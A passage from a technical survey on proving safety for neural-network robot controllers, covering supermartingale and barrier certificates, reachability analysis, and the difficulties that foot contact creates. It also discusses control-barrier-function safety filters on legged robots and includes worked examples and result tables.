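Badings and colleagues also calculate smaller Lipschitz constants by giving each neuron a weight that reflects how strongly it affects the later layers. For a small example network, the usual bound is 10, and the weights lower it to 6. Using the fact that a ReLU is the average of x and |x| lowers it further, to 4.

Their certificates prove a reach-avoid property: with probability at least ρ, the system reaches a target set without first entering the unsafe set. Because U steadily falls by ε, the system cannot wander for ever, but the guarantee ends once it reaches the target.

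The policies and certificates had three hidden layers of 128 neurons. On four tasks with two state variables, the method proved 99.9999% in one to three minutes on average. Without either improvement, the same program reached 99.9% on the easiest task and 80% on two others, and did not succeed on the fourth within the 30-minute limit. On two tasks with three state variables, the new method proved 99.9999% and 99.99%. In a preliminary test with four state variables, five of ten attempts reached 99.99% within 90 minutes.

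The method assumes bounded disturbances and a bounded state space, so the Gaussian pushes would need a cut-off. As with the docking spacecraft, training adjusts the policy along with the certificate, and the proof covers the adjusted policy.

Reinforcement learning might eventually supply the certificate too. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with a suitable reward and under some further assumptions, the value function of a policy that meets its specification with probability 1 encodes a supermartingale certificate. The experiments used only grid worlds with finitely many states.

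### Proofs about learned models

All these checks need equations for the robot's dynamics. When no equations are available, an engineer can train a neural network to predict the next state and prove a safety guarantee for the network. *Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions* (Mazouz, Muvvala and colleagues, 2022) did this for simulated systems with up to six state variables. Each network represented the complete closed loop, including the controller, with Gaussian noise added to its prediction.

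The certificate was a polynomial of degree 4, so its expected value under Gaussian noise has an exact formula, as it does for the standing robot. Mazouz and colleagues divided the safe set into cells and bounded the network in each cell with linear functions. An optimisation program then searched for the polynomial that minimised η + cN. If the guaranteed probability of safety was below 95%, they added a second controller that intervened only in the cells where V could rise too much.

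The table gives their results with linear bounds and the finest grid for each network.

| System | State variables | Hidden layers × neurons | Proven safety probability | With added controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 1 × 64 | 99.5% | not needed |
| Pendulum | 2 | 5 × 64 | 49.2% | 95.1% |
| Cartpole | 4 | 1 × 128 | 59.9% | 98.5% |
| Cartpole | 4 | 2 × 128 | 33.1% | 99.7% |
| Husky (wheeled robot keeping to a lane) | 4 | 1 × 256 | 53.9% | 95.3% |
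| Husky | 5 | 1 × 512 | 0% | 95.1% |
| Acrobot (two-link pendulum) | 6 | 1 × 512 | 8.8% | 95.1% |

The guarantees without the added controller are weaker than their percentages suggest. For the smaller Cartpole network, c was 0.385. Over two steps the bound would allow a failure probability of at least 0.77, so the 59.9% can only refer to a single step. For the smallest Pendulum network, c was 0.005, and the same certificate would guarantee only about a 50% chance of staying safe over 100 steps. The added controller reduced c to 0.000001 in every case shown, so 1,000 steps would lower the guarantee by only a tenth of a percentage point. However, the Cartpole's added controller had two control inputs, a linear and an angular acceleration, whereas the usual Cartpole has one motor, which moves the cart.

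A system with a low proven probability of staying safe may still be safe. Both Pendulum networks imitate the same pendulum under the same kind of controller, yet the proven probability is 99.5% for the shallower network and 49.2% for the deeper one. Much of that difference probably comes from looser bounds on the deeper network. Finer grids raised the percentages but made the calculations longer. Using four times as many cells raised the smaller Cartpole network's percentage from 37.5% to 59.9% and took more than 12 times as long.

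The theorem covers the network plus the assumed noise. For the Husky, this network was trained to imitate two earlier networks working together: one trained to imitate a physics simulator and one trained to control the robot. The noise would have to account for the errors of both imitations, but the proof does not establish that it does. If the final network is wrong at some state by more than the noise allows for, the simulated Husky may leave its lane more often than the bound permits, and so may the real one. Giacobbe and colleagues make the same point about supermartingale certificates in general, and propose monitoring them in operation.

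### Which conditions are tighter

The conditions have several versions, and the choice among them affects how high a probability one can prove for the same system. Cao and colleagues compared the versions for reach-avoid properties without a time limit, so their ranking does not include the bound η + cN.

The strictest version uses two functions. One is a supermartingale certificate with c = 0, and the other must fall by a fixed amount per step until the system reaches the target. This version requires a positive probability of staying safe forever, even after the task is complete, so it proves nothing when the noise is Gaussian and the safe set is bounded.

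Badings and colleagues build on a version that needs only one function, which must fall by a fixed amount at each step. A closely related version requires the function to fall by a fixed percentage instead. Both assume a known set that the system cannot leave under any disturbance, but for many systems the only such set is the whole state space.

A third approach uses a function W that is a lower estimate of the probability of success. W is at most 0 on the unsafe set and at most 1 on the target, and elsewhere it satisfies

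W(x) ≤ λ E[W(next state)], with 0 < λ < 1

This discounted condition doesn't require the system to stay safe forever or to have a set that it never leaves. Cao and colleagues prove that whenever the fixed-amount or fixed-percentage conditions have a solution, a variant of the discounted condition has one too, so the variant can prove at least as much. For a single start state, the discounted condition can in principle prove any probability strictly below the true one. Another version, which replaces the discount with a second, bounded function, can do the same. It is not yet known whether one W always suffices for a whole set of start states.

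The experiments, all with two state variables, mostly agree with the theory. On one system, the strictest version could not prove even 15%, while the discounted version proved 65%. On another, with certificate networks of four neurons per layer, the discounted version proved 80% and the fixed-amount and fixed-percentage versions did not. With eight neurons per layer all three succeeded, so a larger network can make up for a stricter condition. Training can matter more than network size or the choice of condition. On two of the four systems, the search for a neural certificate failed under every condition tried, although polynomials had worked.

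## Why walking robots resist a proof

Almost all the proofs so far concern systems with at most six state variables, and none of those systems walks. Hopper, the smallest of the Gymnasium robots, has twelve state variables and a foot that leaves the floor and lands with every hop. Several of the verifiers' assumptions fail for such a robot.

### Ten cells per axis

Verifiers that split the state space into cells rely on being able to make the cells small. Dividing each of Hopper's 12 state variables into ten intervals gives 10¹² cells. Vertovec and colleagues checked about 1,400 cells per second in their hardest test, the four-variable Cart-Pole. At that speed, checking 10¹² cells would take about 22 years.

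This is only a calculation, and it is too pessimistic in some ways. The graphics card was a 2016 GTX 1060, and a machine a hundred times faster would need less than three months. Hopper's horizontal position doesn't affect its balance on a flat floor, and the policy doesn't observe it, so an engineer can leave it out, which alone reduces the 22 years to about two. The calculation also assumes cells of equal size, whereas real verifiers split cells only where necessary.

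In other ways the estimate is too low. The three million cells for Cart-Pole, including those the verifier later split, work out to about 42 per axis. At that resolution, Hopper would need about 3 × 10¹⁹ cells and 600 million years.

Adaptive splitting also saves less as the number of variables grows, because a larger share of the space lies near an edge. With ten cells per axis, 36% of the cells in a two-dimensional grid touch the outside, compared with 93% in a twelve-dimensional grid. If the certified region is roughly box-shaped, most of it is therefore close to its edge, where h is near zero and the verifier must use its smallest cells.

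Humanoid would take too long to check even with very coarse cells. Splitting the range of each of its 47 state variables in half gives about 140 trillion cells, which would take more than 3,000 years at the same speed.

### When a foot hits the ground

The barrier condition dh/dt ≥ −αh assumes that the state changes continuously, so h must pass through zero before it becomes negative. When a rigid foot hits rigid ground, the velocities change instantly, and h can jump from positive to negative.

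Roboticists describe such motion with a hybrid model. Jimenez Rodriguez, Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Gaits*, define one for a two-legged robot. Ordinary equations of motion apply until the state reaches the guard, which is the set of states where the swinging foot meets the floor. A reset map Δ then turns the state just before the impact into the state just after it. A barrier certificate for a hybrid model needs one more condition:

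h(Δ(x)) ≥ 0 at every guard state x with h(x) ≥ 0

The simplest walker that shows this is the rimless wheel, a hub with spokes but no rim, which rolls down a slope from one spoke to the next. Suppose the wheel has eight 1-metre spokes and all its mass at the hub, and the slope is 0.08 radians (about 4.6°). Let u be the square of the wheel's angular speed as it passes over a vertical spoke. If the wheel has too little energy to get over the spoke, it falls back, and u is a negative number whose size measures the shortfall.

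While the wheel pivots on one spoke, its energy is constant, so u is too. When the next spoke lands, the impact reduces the angular speed by 29%. The slope then makes up for some or all of the loss, and the new value of u is

0.5u + 0.124

Take h = u − 0.1. Between impacts dh/dt = 0, so the usual barrier condition holds wherever h ≥ 0. At each impact h becomes 0.5h + 0.074, which is positive if h was not negative before. A wheel that starts downhill with h ≥ 0 therefore keeps rolling for as long as the slope continues. (At very high speeds the wheel would leave the ground, and the model would no longer apply.)

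On a flatter slope of 0.02 radians, u becomes 0.5u − 0.523 at each impact. The condition between impacts still holds, because dh/dt is zero there. But a wheel with u = 0.5 has u = −0.27 after the next impact, so it doesn't get over the next spoke. A verifier that checked only the motion between impacts would certify a wheel that soon stops.

A walking robot has many kinds of impact, unlike the wheel, which has one. If each of Ant's four feet can be off the floor, sticking to it or sliding, there are 3⁴ = 81 combinations, each with its own equations of motion. According to Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues, engineers who design gaits by optimisation either fix the times and places of contact in advance, which makes the gait vulnerable to disturbances, or use extra computation to search through the possible contacts. A proof about a learned policy can't fix the order of contacts in advance,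 because a push may change which foot lands first.

### MuJoCo's softened contact

MuJoCo has no instantaneous impacts, because it lets bodies sink slightly into each other and pushes them apart over several steps. At each physics step, it finds the acceleration a that minimises

½(a − a₀)ᵀM(a − a₀) + s(Ja − a_ref)

Here a₀ is the acceleration the robot would have without contact, and M is the matrix of its masses and inertias. J converts the robot's acceleration into accelerations at the contact points, and a_ref is the acceleration there that would separate the bodies at the desired rate. The function s penalises contact accelerations that fall short of a_ref. Each Hopper control step contains four physics steps, so the simulator solves at least four of these problems per action.

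Softening spreads the impact over time, but the dynamics still change abruptly. With the default settings, a contact behaves roughly like a damped spring with a time constant of 0.02 seconds. If a small mass touches the floor at 1 metre per second, it decelerates at about 100 metres per second squared. Just above the floor, the same mass at the same speed is still in free fall, accelerating downwards at about 10 metres per second squared. The damping starts as soon as the contact becomes active, so the acceleration jumps from one value to the other.

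A verifier has to bound the dynamics over a whole cell. If the cell contains both heights, the bounds on the acceleration must span everything from 10 downwards to 100 upwards, however small the cell is. Vertovec and colleagues assume that the equations of motion are continuous. Their method bounds the error of its linear approximation with second derivatives or, if there is no simple formula, with a Lipschitz constant, and neither exists at the jump.

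α,β-CROWN can handle functions with jumps only if someone supplies linear bounds for them, and the contact solver has a further problem. Li and colleagues specify that the program to be verified must be a finite graph of operations without loops. A contact solver repeats the same calculation until the result is accurate enough, so the number of repetitions depends on the state. An engineer could write out a fixed number of repetitions, but the proof would then apply to that shortened solver. The bounds would also tend to widen with every repetition.

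Another option is to describe the solution instead of the procedure that finds it. With MuJoCo's pyramid-shaped approximation of friction, each contact force at the minimum is a ReLU of the amount by which Ja falls short of a_ref. A mixed-integer program could represent each force with one binary variable, as it does for a neuron. However, M and J depend on the robot's posture through sines, cosines and products. Each cell would need bounds on how M and J vary, and on which bodies touch and where. No published verifier appears to do this for a Gymnasium robot.

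### What runs alone cannot prove

Without a robot's equations or a known limit on how fast its dynamics vary, no finite number of runs can prove that it is safe from every starting state. Suppose an engineer records a million safe runs of such a robot. A second robot could behave identically in every state those runs visited and still fall when started in a small region that none of them entered. Both robots fit the data, so the data alone cannot prove that the first one is safe.

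Many reinforcement learning programs treat MuJoCo as a black box, sending it an action and reading back the next state. A proof method that does the same has the problem described above, even though someone could in principle analyse MuJoCo's public code.

With a Lipschitz constant, one safe run can also prove that nearby starting states are safe, but over a long run the region it covers can become tiny. Suppose one control step increases the distance between two nearby states by at most 1%. Over 1,000 steps, the length of a standard run, the distance could grow by a factor of about 21,000. A run that stays at least 0.1 units from the unsafe set then proves safety only for starting states within about 5 millionths of a unit of its own.

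Contact with the ground makes it hard to bound, one time step at a time, how far apart two nearby states can move. If two robots are in almost the same state but one lands slightly before the other, then for a moment only the first has lost its downward velocity. The distance between their states is then large, no matter how close they were before. It may shrink again once the second robot lands, but a bound computed one time step at a time doesn't account for that.

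### A safe region around a gait

A standing robot's safe region surrounds a posture it can hold. A walking robot passes through postures in which it could not stop, and whether one of them is dangerous depends on the phase of the step. A forward lean may be normal just before the front foot lands but the start of a fall just after the back foot leaves the ground. The safe region therefore has to follow the whole cycle, like a tube around a closed curve in the state space.

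The rimless wheel shows why a fixed limit on a single variable is not enough. In steady rolling on the steeper slope, its squared angular speed is 0.25 as the supporting spoke passes vertical, rises to 2.4 just before impact and drops to 1.2 just after. A rule that this value must stay above 1 would reject the wheel's normal gait at every step. The certificate works because it combines speed and angle into an energy that stays constant between impacts. A certificate for Hopper would require finding a similar combination of eleven or twelve variables.

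One can also look at the robot only once per step, for instance just after each impact. The function from one such state to the next is called a Poincaré map. For the wheel, this map is 0.5u + 0.124, and the discrete-time barrier condition applies to it directly. Looking only at the moment of impact also removes one variable, since the floor then fixes the position of the foot.

For most robots the map has no formula, so the verifier must bound the motion throughout the step. If one hop takes 0.4 seconds, Hopper's policy acts 50 times between one landing and the next, and errors in the bounds can build up each time. The proof must also show that the robot does not fall between landings.

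Classical proofs about walking usually show that a robot returns to an exactly repeating gait after a small disturbance. Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues object that recovering from a push can require steps that do not repeat, and that a periodic gait may be impossible on fixed stepping stones. They require only that the robot stay within a set of acceptable walking states. This requirement suits learned policies better, because reinforcement learning does not force a policy to settle into an exact cycle. But the set must include all the variation between steps, which makes it larger and harder to check.

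### The policy's inputs

Policies for legged robots often receive earlier observations or their own previous action along with the current observation, and from these they can estimate quantities that the sensors do not measure. Everything the policy stores from earlier steps becomes part of the closed loop's state.

If Hopper's policy received the current observation and the previous four, the next state would depend on 12 + 4 × 11 = 56 numbers. Most combinations of these numbers can't occur, since all five observations come from the same motion. But a verifier that starts from a box treats the numbers as independent, so it may reject a certificate because of a history the robot could never have.

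The standard versions of Ant and Humanoid have a related problem even without memory. Their observations include contact forces, which the simulator's contact solver calculates. To bound the policy's output, a verifier must first bound the solver's output.

Training programs also usually rescale each input by subtracting its average and dividing by its spread. If the program keeps updating these statistics after training, they too become part of the state. Freezing them makes the rescaling one more linear layer, which any verifier can handle. The rescaling can still loosen the bounds, because dividing by a spread of 0.05, for example, makes the policy 20 times steeper in that input.

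Larger networks contain more neurons that may switch within a cell, and the error in the linear bounds accumulates from layer to layer. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, a survey by Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), describes a general conflict in which the complexity that makes learned policies capable also seems to limit how much confidence anyone can have in them.

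### Twelve state variables without feet

The best evidence of what current tools can verify about systems controlled by a neural policy comes from ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for verification software. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives results for four tools on 12 problems, none of which involves a leg or a foot in contact with the ground.

The tools use reachability analysis instead of barrier certificates. They start with a box of states and calculate, one control step at a time, a set that contains every state the system could reach. If this set never includes an unsafe state, the system is safe from every start in the box for the time the calculation covers.

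| Problem | State variables | Control step | Time covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | 12 | 0.1 s | 5 s | two tools proved it; a third succeeded only with a much smaller start box |
| Airplane | 12 | 0.1 s | 2 s | three tools found a violation |
| Attitude control of a rigid body | 6 | 0.1 s | 3 s | proven |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 1 s | 40 s | no proof for the full start box |
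| CartPole | 4 | 0.02 s | 10 s | one tool proved it, with a smaller start box |

The quadrotor has as many state variables as Hopper. The quadrotor's policy has three hidden layers of 64 neurons and must bring the aircraft to a given height and keep it there. The tool CORA took 33 seconds to prove that it does. CROWN-Reach, which builds on α,β-CROWN, divided the box of starting states into 1,024 parts and took 58 minutes.

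This does not mean that the tools can verify Hopper. Only six of the quadrotor's variables, its positions and velocities, vary at the start, each within ±0.4. Its angles and rates of rotation start at exactly zero, so the proof doesn't cover a quadrotor that begins with even a slight tilt. The third tool, JuliaReach, succeeded only with ±0.4 reduced to ±0.004, which leaves one trillionth of the original six-dimensional box.

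The CartPole problem has only four variables, but its policy acts 500 times in 10 seconds. CORA proved it after shrinking the start box to 40% of its width in each dimension, or less than 3% of its volume. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that frequent control steps make the calculated sets larger than necessary, because each interaction between the network and the state can add error. The quadrotor's policy acts 50 times in 5 seconds, and Hopper's would act 625 times in the same period.

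A barrier certificate avoids this build-up because its condition covers only a single step. In the competition's docking problem, CORA's calculated set grew out of control even though the simulated runs looked stable. Mandal and colleagues verified a chain of certificates for a spacecraft with the same mass and speed limit. The two results are not directly comparable, because the policies differ and the competition's spacecraft starts 70 to 106 metres away along each axis, compared with at most 11 metres for the chain. Unlike reachability analysis, a certificate also requires someone to find a suitable function h first.

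How a policy was trained can affect verification as much as its size does. In a navigation problem with four state variables, two policies had the same layers, but one was trained on sets of states and the other on single states. CORA took 2.3 seconds to verify the policy trained on sets and 412 seconds to verify the other. JuliaReach could verify only the policy trained on sets.

All the policies in the competition had at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers. Sasaki and colleagues note that tools can analyse much larger networks outside a control loop. The organisers used the same 12 problems in 2025 and 2026. JuliaReach became much faster on several of them, while the other tools took about as long as before. The tools could solve nearly the same problems in both years.

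### Proofs for small walkers

Researchers have proven properties of walking models with contact, but the models are much smaller than Hopper and most have no neural network. The standard example is the compass gait, a planar walker with two straight legs joined at the hip. Its four state variables are the angle and angular velocity of each leg.

In 2011 Ian Manchester, Russ Tedrake and colleagues analysed the rimless wheel and the compass gait with sum-of-squares programming. This method proves that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares. For example, x² − 2x + 2 equals (x − 1)² + 1, so it can't be negative. An optimisation program searches for a polynomial certificate and the squares at the same time. The result is a region of attraction, a set of states from which the walker returns to its regular gait.

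Sum-of-squares programming handles impacts by adding a condition for the reset map, but it requires polynomials throughout. An engineer has to replace the sines and cosines in the equations of motion with polynomials, and a ReLU or tanh policy needs a similar replacement. The calculation also grows quickly with the number of variables. Writing a polynomial of degree 6 as a sum of squares requires a matrix with 35 rows for four variables and 455 for twelve.

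In 2022, Jason Choi, Somil Bansal and colleagues calculated regions of attraction for walking models on a grid of states, extending the calculation to include the jumps at impact. Their method accounts for motor limits and bounded disturbances, and it also produces a controller. But like other grid methods, it is limited to about five variables. The values between grid points are approximate, so a strict proof would also need a bound on that error.

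Researchers have also applied reachability analysis to planar walkers. *Differentiable Invariant Sets for Hybrid Limit Cycles with Application to Legged Robots* (2026) gives a condition under which the set of reachable states of a periodic hybrid system is forward invariant. The paper uses this condition to design a controller for a planar walker and to certify a forward invariant set around the gait. The related *Finite-Step Invariant Sets for Hybrid Systems with Probabilistic Guarantees* (2026) gives only a probabilistic guarantee.

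In 2020 Lars Lindemann and colleagues learned control barrier functions for hybrid systems from examples of safe behaviour and tested them on a simulated compass gait. They also derived conditions on the data that guarantee a learned function is correct. As with any control barrier function, even a correct one would not prove that a separately trained policy is safe.

Neural Gaits combines a neural policy, barrier conditions and a real walking robot. The robot, AMBER-3M, moves in a plane and has four motorised joints. Its model has ten state variables. Eight describe how far the joints are from their target angles and velocities, and the other two describe the motion that no motor controls directly. If a low-level controller keeps the joints exactly on target, these two variables are enough to describe the robot's state, and roboticists call their motion the zero dynamics. The policy takes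 these two variables and outputs the four target angles.

Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues then defined walking by a set of conditions. The torso must stay between −0.31 and 0.05 radians, and the swinging foot must clear the ground. Three more conditions apply around the moment of impact, including a limit on how far the impact can move the two variables. They imposed these conditions in a region around the guard, not just on it, so that the policy can cope with a foot that lands slightly early or late. The trained policy made the real robot walk even though the model was inaccurate.

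The loss function adds up every violation over the whole region, and Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues prove that the zero dynamics are safe if the loss is exactly zero. But they estimated the loss from random samples, which leaves the states in between unchecked. A verifier could probably check those states too, since the problem has only two variables and checks of that size took Vertovec and colleagues between seconds and minutes.

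Extending the result to all ten variables is harder. A further theorem does this for the smooth part of the motion, provided that the joints converge quickly to their targets and the barrier condition holds with some margin. The theorem does not cover impacts, which the researchers leave for future work.

A limited search of the literature up to 2026 found no work that clearly gives a sound proof for a neural policy controlling a robot with foot contact, even for a walker as simple as the compass gait.

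## Safety filters on legged robots

A safety filter corrects a policy's actions while the robot runs. Its guarantee relies on a control barrier function (CBF), a function h for which some allowed action always keeps the robot in the safe region. The guarantee holds only if the filter chooses such an action. The proof doesn't have to cover the policy network, but researchers still have to find a valid h for a robot with dozens of state variables and feet that hit the ground. They have tried finding h for a simpler model of the robot, learning h for the whole body, and simulating the next few footsteps instead of using h.

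### The closest safe action

At every control step, the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise ‖u − π(x)‖² over the allowed actions u,
subject to dh/dt(x, u) ≥ −αh(x)

If the policy's action π(x) satisfies the condition, the filter leaves it alone. Otherwise it picks the nearest action that does.

Take the drifting robot, whose policy puts its pressure point at 0.9ξ, with h = 0.0064 − ξ² and α = 1. At ξ = 0.07 the condition is

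0.42(p − 0.07) ≥ −0.0015, or p ≥ 0.0664

The policy outputs 0.063, so the filter raises it to 0.0664. The capture point still moves outwards, but at about half the speed, and it can't get past 0.08. At ξ = 0.03, the filter accepts any pressure point of −0.0006 or higher, so the policy's 0.027 passes unchanged.

A robot with many motors works the same way if the actions enter the dynamics linearly. The condition then has the form a · u ≥ b, where a and b depend on the state, and the nearest acceptable action to a rejected one is

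u = π(x) + a (b − a · π(x)) / ‖a‖²

This formula handles one condition and does not account for limits on the actions. With several conditions or torque limits, the filter needs to solve a quadratic program, which means minimising a squared distance under linear constraints. Solvers for this are fast enough for real robots.

### Filters on a simplified model

Suppose a humanoid walks towards a line on the floor that it must not cross, and let d be its distance from the line. The simplest model treats the robot as a point whose forward velocity v the filter can set directly. With h = d, dh/dt is −v, and the condition becomes a speed limit:

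v ≤ αd

With α = 2 per second, a robot told to walk at 1 metre per second must start slowing down half a metre away. The learned walking policy receives the reduced velocity as its command and works out the joint movements. The proof takes one line, but it treats the robot as a point that follows every velocity command instantly, so it does not show that the robot will stay upright.

A real robot needs time to brake. Following the limit v = αd requires a deceleration of αv, which is 2 metres per second squared when braking begins. If the robot can manage only 0.8 metres per second squared, it needs 0.625 metres to stop and ends up 12.5 centimetres over the line. With α = 0.5, it would start slowing 2 metres from the line and never need to decelerate at more than 0.5 metres per second squared.

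Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, ran into this problem with a simulated point that must stay within 1 unit of the middle and cannot accelerate by more than 1. They trained a policy whose reward encouraged the point to leave this range, with a filter that ignored the acceleration limit. The filter kept 99.95% of runs safe with α = 0.5 and none with α = 3.

### How tracking error widens the safe set

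Input-to-state safety describes what remains of the guarantee when the robot follows its commands imperfectly. Suppose its real velocity differs from the command by at most E. Then

dh/dt ≥ −αh − E

The right-hand side is zero at h = −E/α, so h cannot fall below that value. The robot therefore stays within a slightly larger set, whose edge lies E/α beyond the original one. With E = 0.15 metres per second and α = 2, the robot may cross the original edge by up to 7.5 centimetres. With a smaller α, the same error can carry the robot further, but the required braking is gentler, which usually makes the error smaller.

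Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots*, add a margin to the condition to compensate:

dh/dt ≥ −αh + ‖∇h‖²/ε

Here dh/dt is the rate of change that the simplified model predicts. For the robot at the line, the condition lowers the speed limit to αd − 1/ε. With ε = 10, the margin is 0.1 metres per second, and the worst overshoot shrinks from 7.5 to 2.5 centimetres. With ε = 5, the robot would always stay at least 2.5 centimetres short of the line, but it would stop 10 centimetres short even if its tracking were perfect. For a general h, completing the square shows that h never falls below −εE²/(4α).

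Lee and colleagues used the condition on TOCABI, a humanoid 1.8 metres tall with 33 joints. Their simplified model consists of the robot's position and joint angles, and the filter adjusts the velocities. It keeps the joints within their limits and prevents the limbs from hitting each other or nearby objects. A separate controller, which uses the full equations of motion and is not learned, then finds torques that track these velocities and keep the robot balanced.

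In simulation, every link was 20% heavier than the controller assumed. Without a filter, a hand following a circular path went more than 5 centimetres into the torso. With the ordinary CBF condition, about half of the collisions remained at every α tested. The version with the margin prevented all collisions for ε = 10 and α up to 30. At higher values of α, the commands jittered near the boundary and collisions returned. Collisions also became more frequent as ε increased. The real robot, TOCABI, weighed 102 kilograms instead of the 96 in its model, and the filter kept both hands within 62 centimetres of the shoulders while it balanced on one leg.

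The joint angles provably stay in the enlarged set if the tracking error is bounded and the filter always finds a solution. Lee and colleagues assume this bound instead of deriving it from the robot, and they tune α and ε by hand. The width of the enlarged set is therefore unknown, and the evidence that it is narrow enough comes from experiments.

*Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar bound for a learned policy. Its filter adjusts accelerations using the robot's full equations of motion, plus a running estimate of contact forces and modelling errors. If the error in acceleration stays below δ, joint speeds can exceed their limits by at most δ/λ, where λ corresponds to α.

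In simulation, the estimate was nearly exact, and the filter allowed no violations of the limits on joint positions, speeds, torques and self-collisions. On a real Unitree H1, a humanoid with 19 motorised joints, it reduced violations from 10.04 to 0.80 per second. Meeting all these limits would still not show that the robot stays upright.

SHIELD (2025), Lizhi Yang and colleagues' filter for humanoids, handles model error by learning the dynamics and applying the CBF condition to the expected value of h at the next step. Like the supermartingale certificates, this can bound the probability of a violation over a limited time, but only for the learned model.

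### A learned value for the whole body

A safety filter cannot use a point model to work out how to make a four-legged robot jump. In *Winning a Won Game* (September 2026), Oh, Nguyen and colleagues learn values for all 36 state variables of a Unitree Go2. The robot has to jump across a 25-centimetre gap, land without falling and stay safe on the far side.

They split the task into two value functions. The stay value V_S(x) is the largest safety margin the robot can maintain forever on the far side, starting from x, against the worst allowed pushes. When V_S(x) ≥ 0, the robot has landed in a state from which it can remain safe. The reach value V_R(x) is at least zero when the robot can reach such a state without first falling or landing in a state from which it would later fall. The filter uses V_R until the robot has landed safely and V_S from then on.

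Neither value requires equations of motion, because a further network Q takes the state, a candidate action and a push, and estimates the value that results. The filter looks for the action closest to the policy's with

Q(x, u, worst push) ≥ β(V(x))

where β is a rule such as β(V) = (1 − α)V, which gives the discrete-time barrier condition. Another network, trained as an adversary, supplies the worst push.

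Oh and colleagues prove that, with exact values, some action always satisfies the condition, so the robot never enters a state from which the task has become impossible. The proof excludes certain states where V_R is exactly zero, and it does not guarantee that the robot will cross. A robot that stands still on the near side forever may also satisfy the condition, since it could still jump later.

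In the experiments, the underlying policy only walked towards the far side, so the crouch and the take-off came from the filter's corrections. The simulated adversary pushed the torso with up to 30 newtons, in any direction and at any point. Oh and colleagues compared their filter with two others, one that only avoids falls and one that also aims for the far side but ignores what happens after arrival. They tested each filter in 1,000 simulated episodes.

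| Filter | No safety failure | Reached the far side | Crossed and stayed safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids failure only | 85.6% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| Reaches the far side | 63.4% | 87.4% | 63.3% |
| Reaches it and stays safe | 86.9% | 89.7% | 86.9% |

The results are good evidence for including the landing in the value function, but the learned filter falls short of the exact filter in the theorem. An exact filter would never let the robot fall from a start where the task is possible, yet 131 of the 1,000 episodes contained a safety failure. Either the learned values were wrong at some states, or some episodes began where no controller could have succeeded, and we can't tell which from the success rates. Oh and colleagues state that their guarantees do not automatically extend to the learned values. They show the Go2 making the jump on hardware but report no success rate.

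### Looking ahead in a simulator

Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues (2026), in *Shield-Loco*, use neither a simplified model nor a barrier function. Their policy for the Go2 takes desired foot positions as input, and the filter changes those positions instead of the joint commands. It works in four steps:

1. It simulates the robot and policy in MuJoCo for the next five footsteps, about 150 physics steps.
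2. If the simulated robot hits nothing, the planned footsteps go to the policy unchanged.
3. Otherwise the filter generates 512 variations of the plan, moves any target that lies on an obstacle, and simulates them all. It then averages the plans, giving more weight to those with better scores, and repeats the process twice.
4. The policy receives the first footstep of the result.

The score rewards good walking, subtracts a large penalty for collisions, and includes a learned estimate of what happens after the fifth footstep. The filter plans about three times a second, while the policy acts 50 times a second.

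The test scenes contained many small objects, such as phones and cables, that the robot must not step on. The filter had each object's position, but the robot still touched an obstacle during about 30 time steps per episode, fewer than with two filters that modelled the robot as a unicycle. Shirwatkar and colleagues attribute most of the remaining contacts to legs swinging through the air and to extra steps that the policy took between targets.

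Looking further ahead did not help. With one version of the optimiser, going from six footsteps to eight increased the calculation time from 0.32 to 0.80 seconds and the number of time steps with contact from 29.5 to 40.2. The robot keeps walking while the filter calculates, so a slow plan is out of date by the time it is ready.

Shirwatkar and colleagues acknowledge that they do not prove their filter safe. Yun and colleagues also simulate ahead, but they can guarantee safety because every accepted run ends in a small region where a simple controller provably keeps the robot safe. Without such a region, five safe footsteps do not rule out a collision on the sixth. In Shirwatkar and colleagues' filter, the collision penalty is also only part of a score, so the filter may return a plan predicted to fail if it has found nothing better.

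### Training with a filter and then removing it

A filter that runs on the robot needs computing time and a good estimate of the state. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) therefore use a filter only during training, hoping that the policy learns to avoid the actions the filter would correct.

During training, the simulator executes the filtered action. The reward also penalizes proposed actions that violate the CBF condition, and includes a second penalty that grows with the distance between the proposed and filtered actions. To see which part matters, Yang and colleagues trained policies to move a point to a goal among obstacles and tested each policy in 1,000 random layouts.

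| Training | Success with the filter on | Success without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalties | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalties only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

When the filter was removed, the policy trained with the filter alone did worse than a policy with no safety training. This makes sense because the filter had corrected dangerous proposed actions before they caused collisions, and the reward did not discourage them. Most of the safety that remains without the filter seems to come from the penalties, since training with both raised success by less than one percentage point over training with penalties alone. The difference was larger when the point's motion had random errors, with 91.7% success for both and 87.6% for penalties alone.

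Yang and colleagues then trained policies for the Unitree G1 humanoid with simple barrier functions, such as the distance from the swinging foot to the next stair. Without a filter, the real robot walked around obstacles even though its velocity command pointed at them. It also climbed stairs 0.3 metres high, on which a policy trained without the CBF terms stumbled. They reported no failure rates for these demonstrations.

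They also prove that a filter designed for continuous time nearly keeps its guarantee in a simulator with short time steps. This theorem covers a point model with the filter running, so it does not apply to the policy once the filter is removed.

Training a policy with a filter can also help when the filter stays in place after training. A policy trained separately may keep proposing actions that the filter overrides, which makes it perform worse on the task. On a simulated point, Zhang and colleagues found that a policy trained with the filter earned more reward than one trained without it, and kept 100% of runs safe rather than 97.5%.

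### When no action satisfies the condition

The optimisation problem has no solution if no allowed action satisfies the constraint. For example, if a push moves the standing robot to ξ = 0.12, the condition with α = 1 requires a pressure point of at least 0.131, but the foot ends at 0.1. A valid CBF guarantees a solution inside its region, but a push stronger than the designer allowed for can move the robot outside it.

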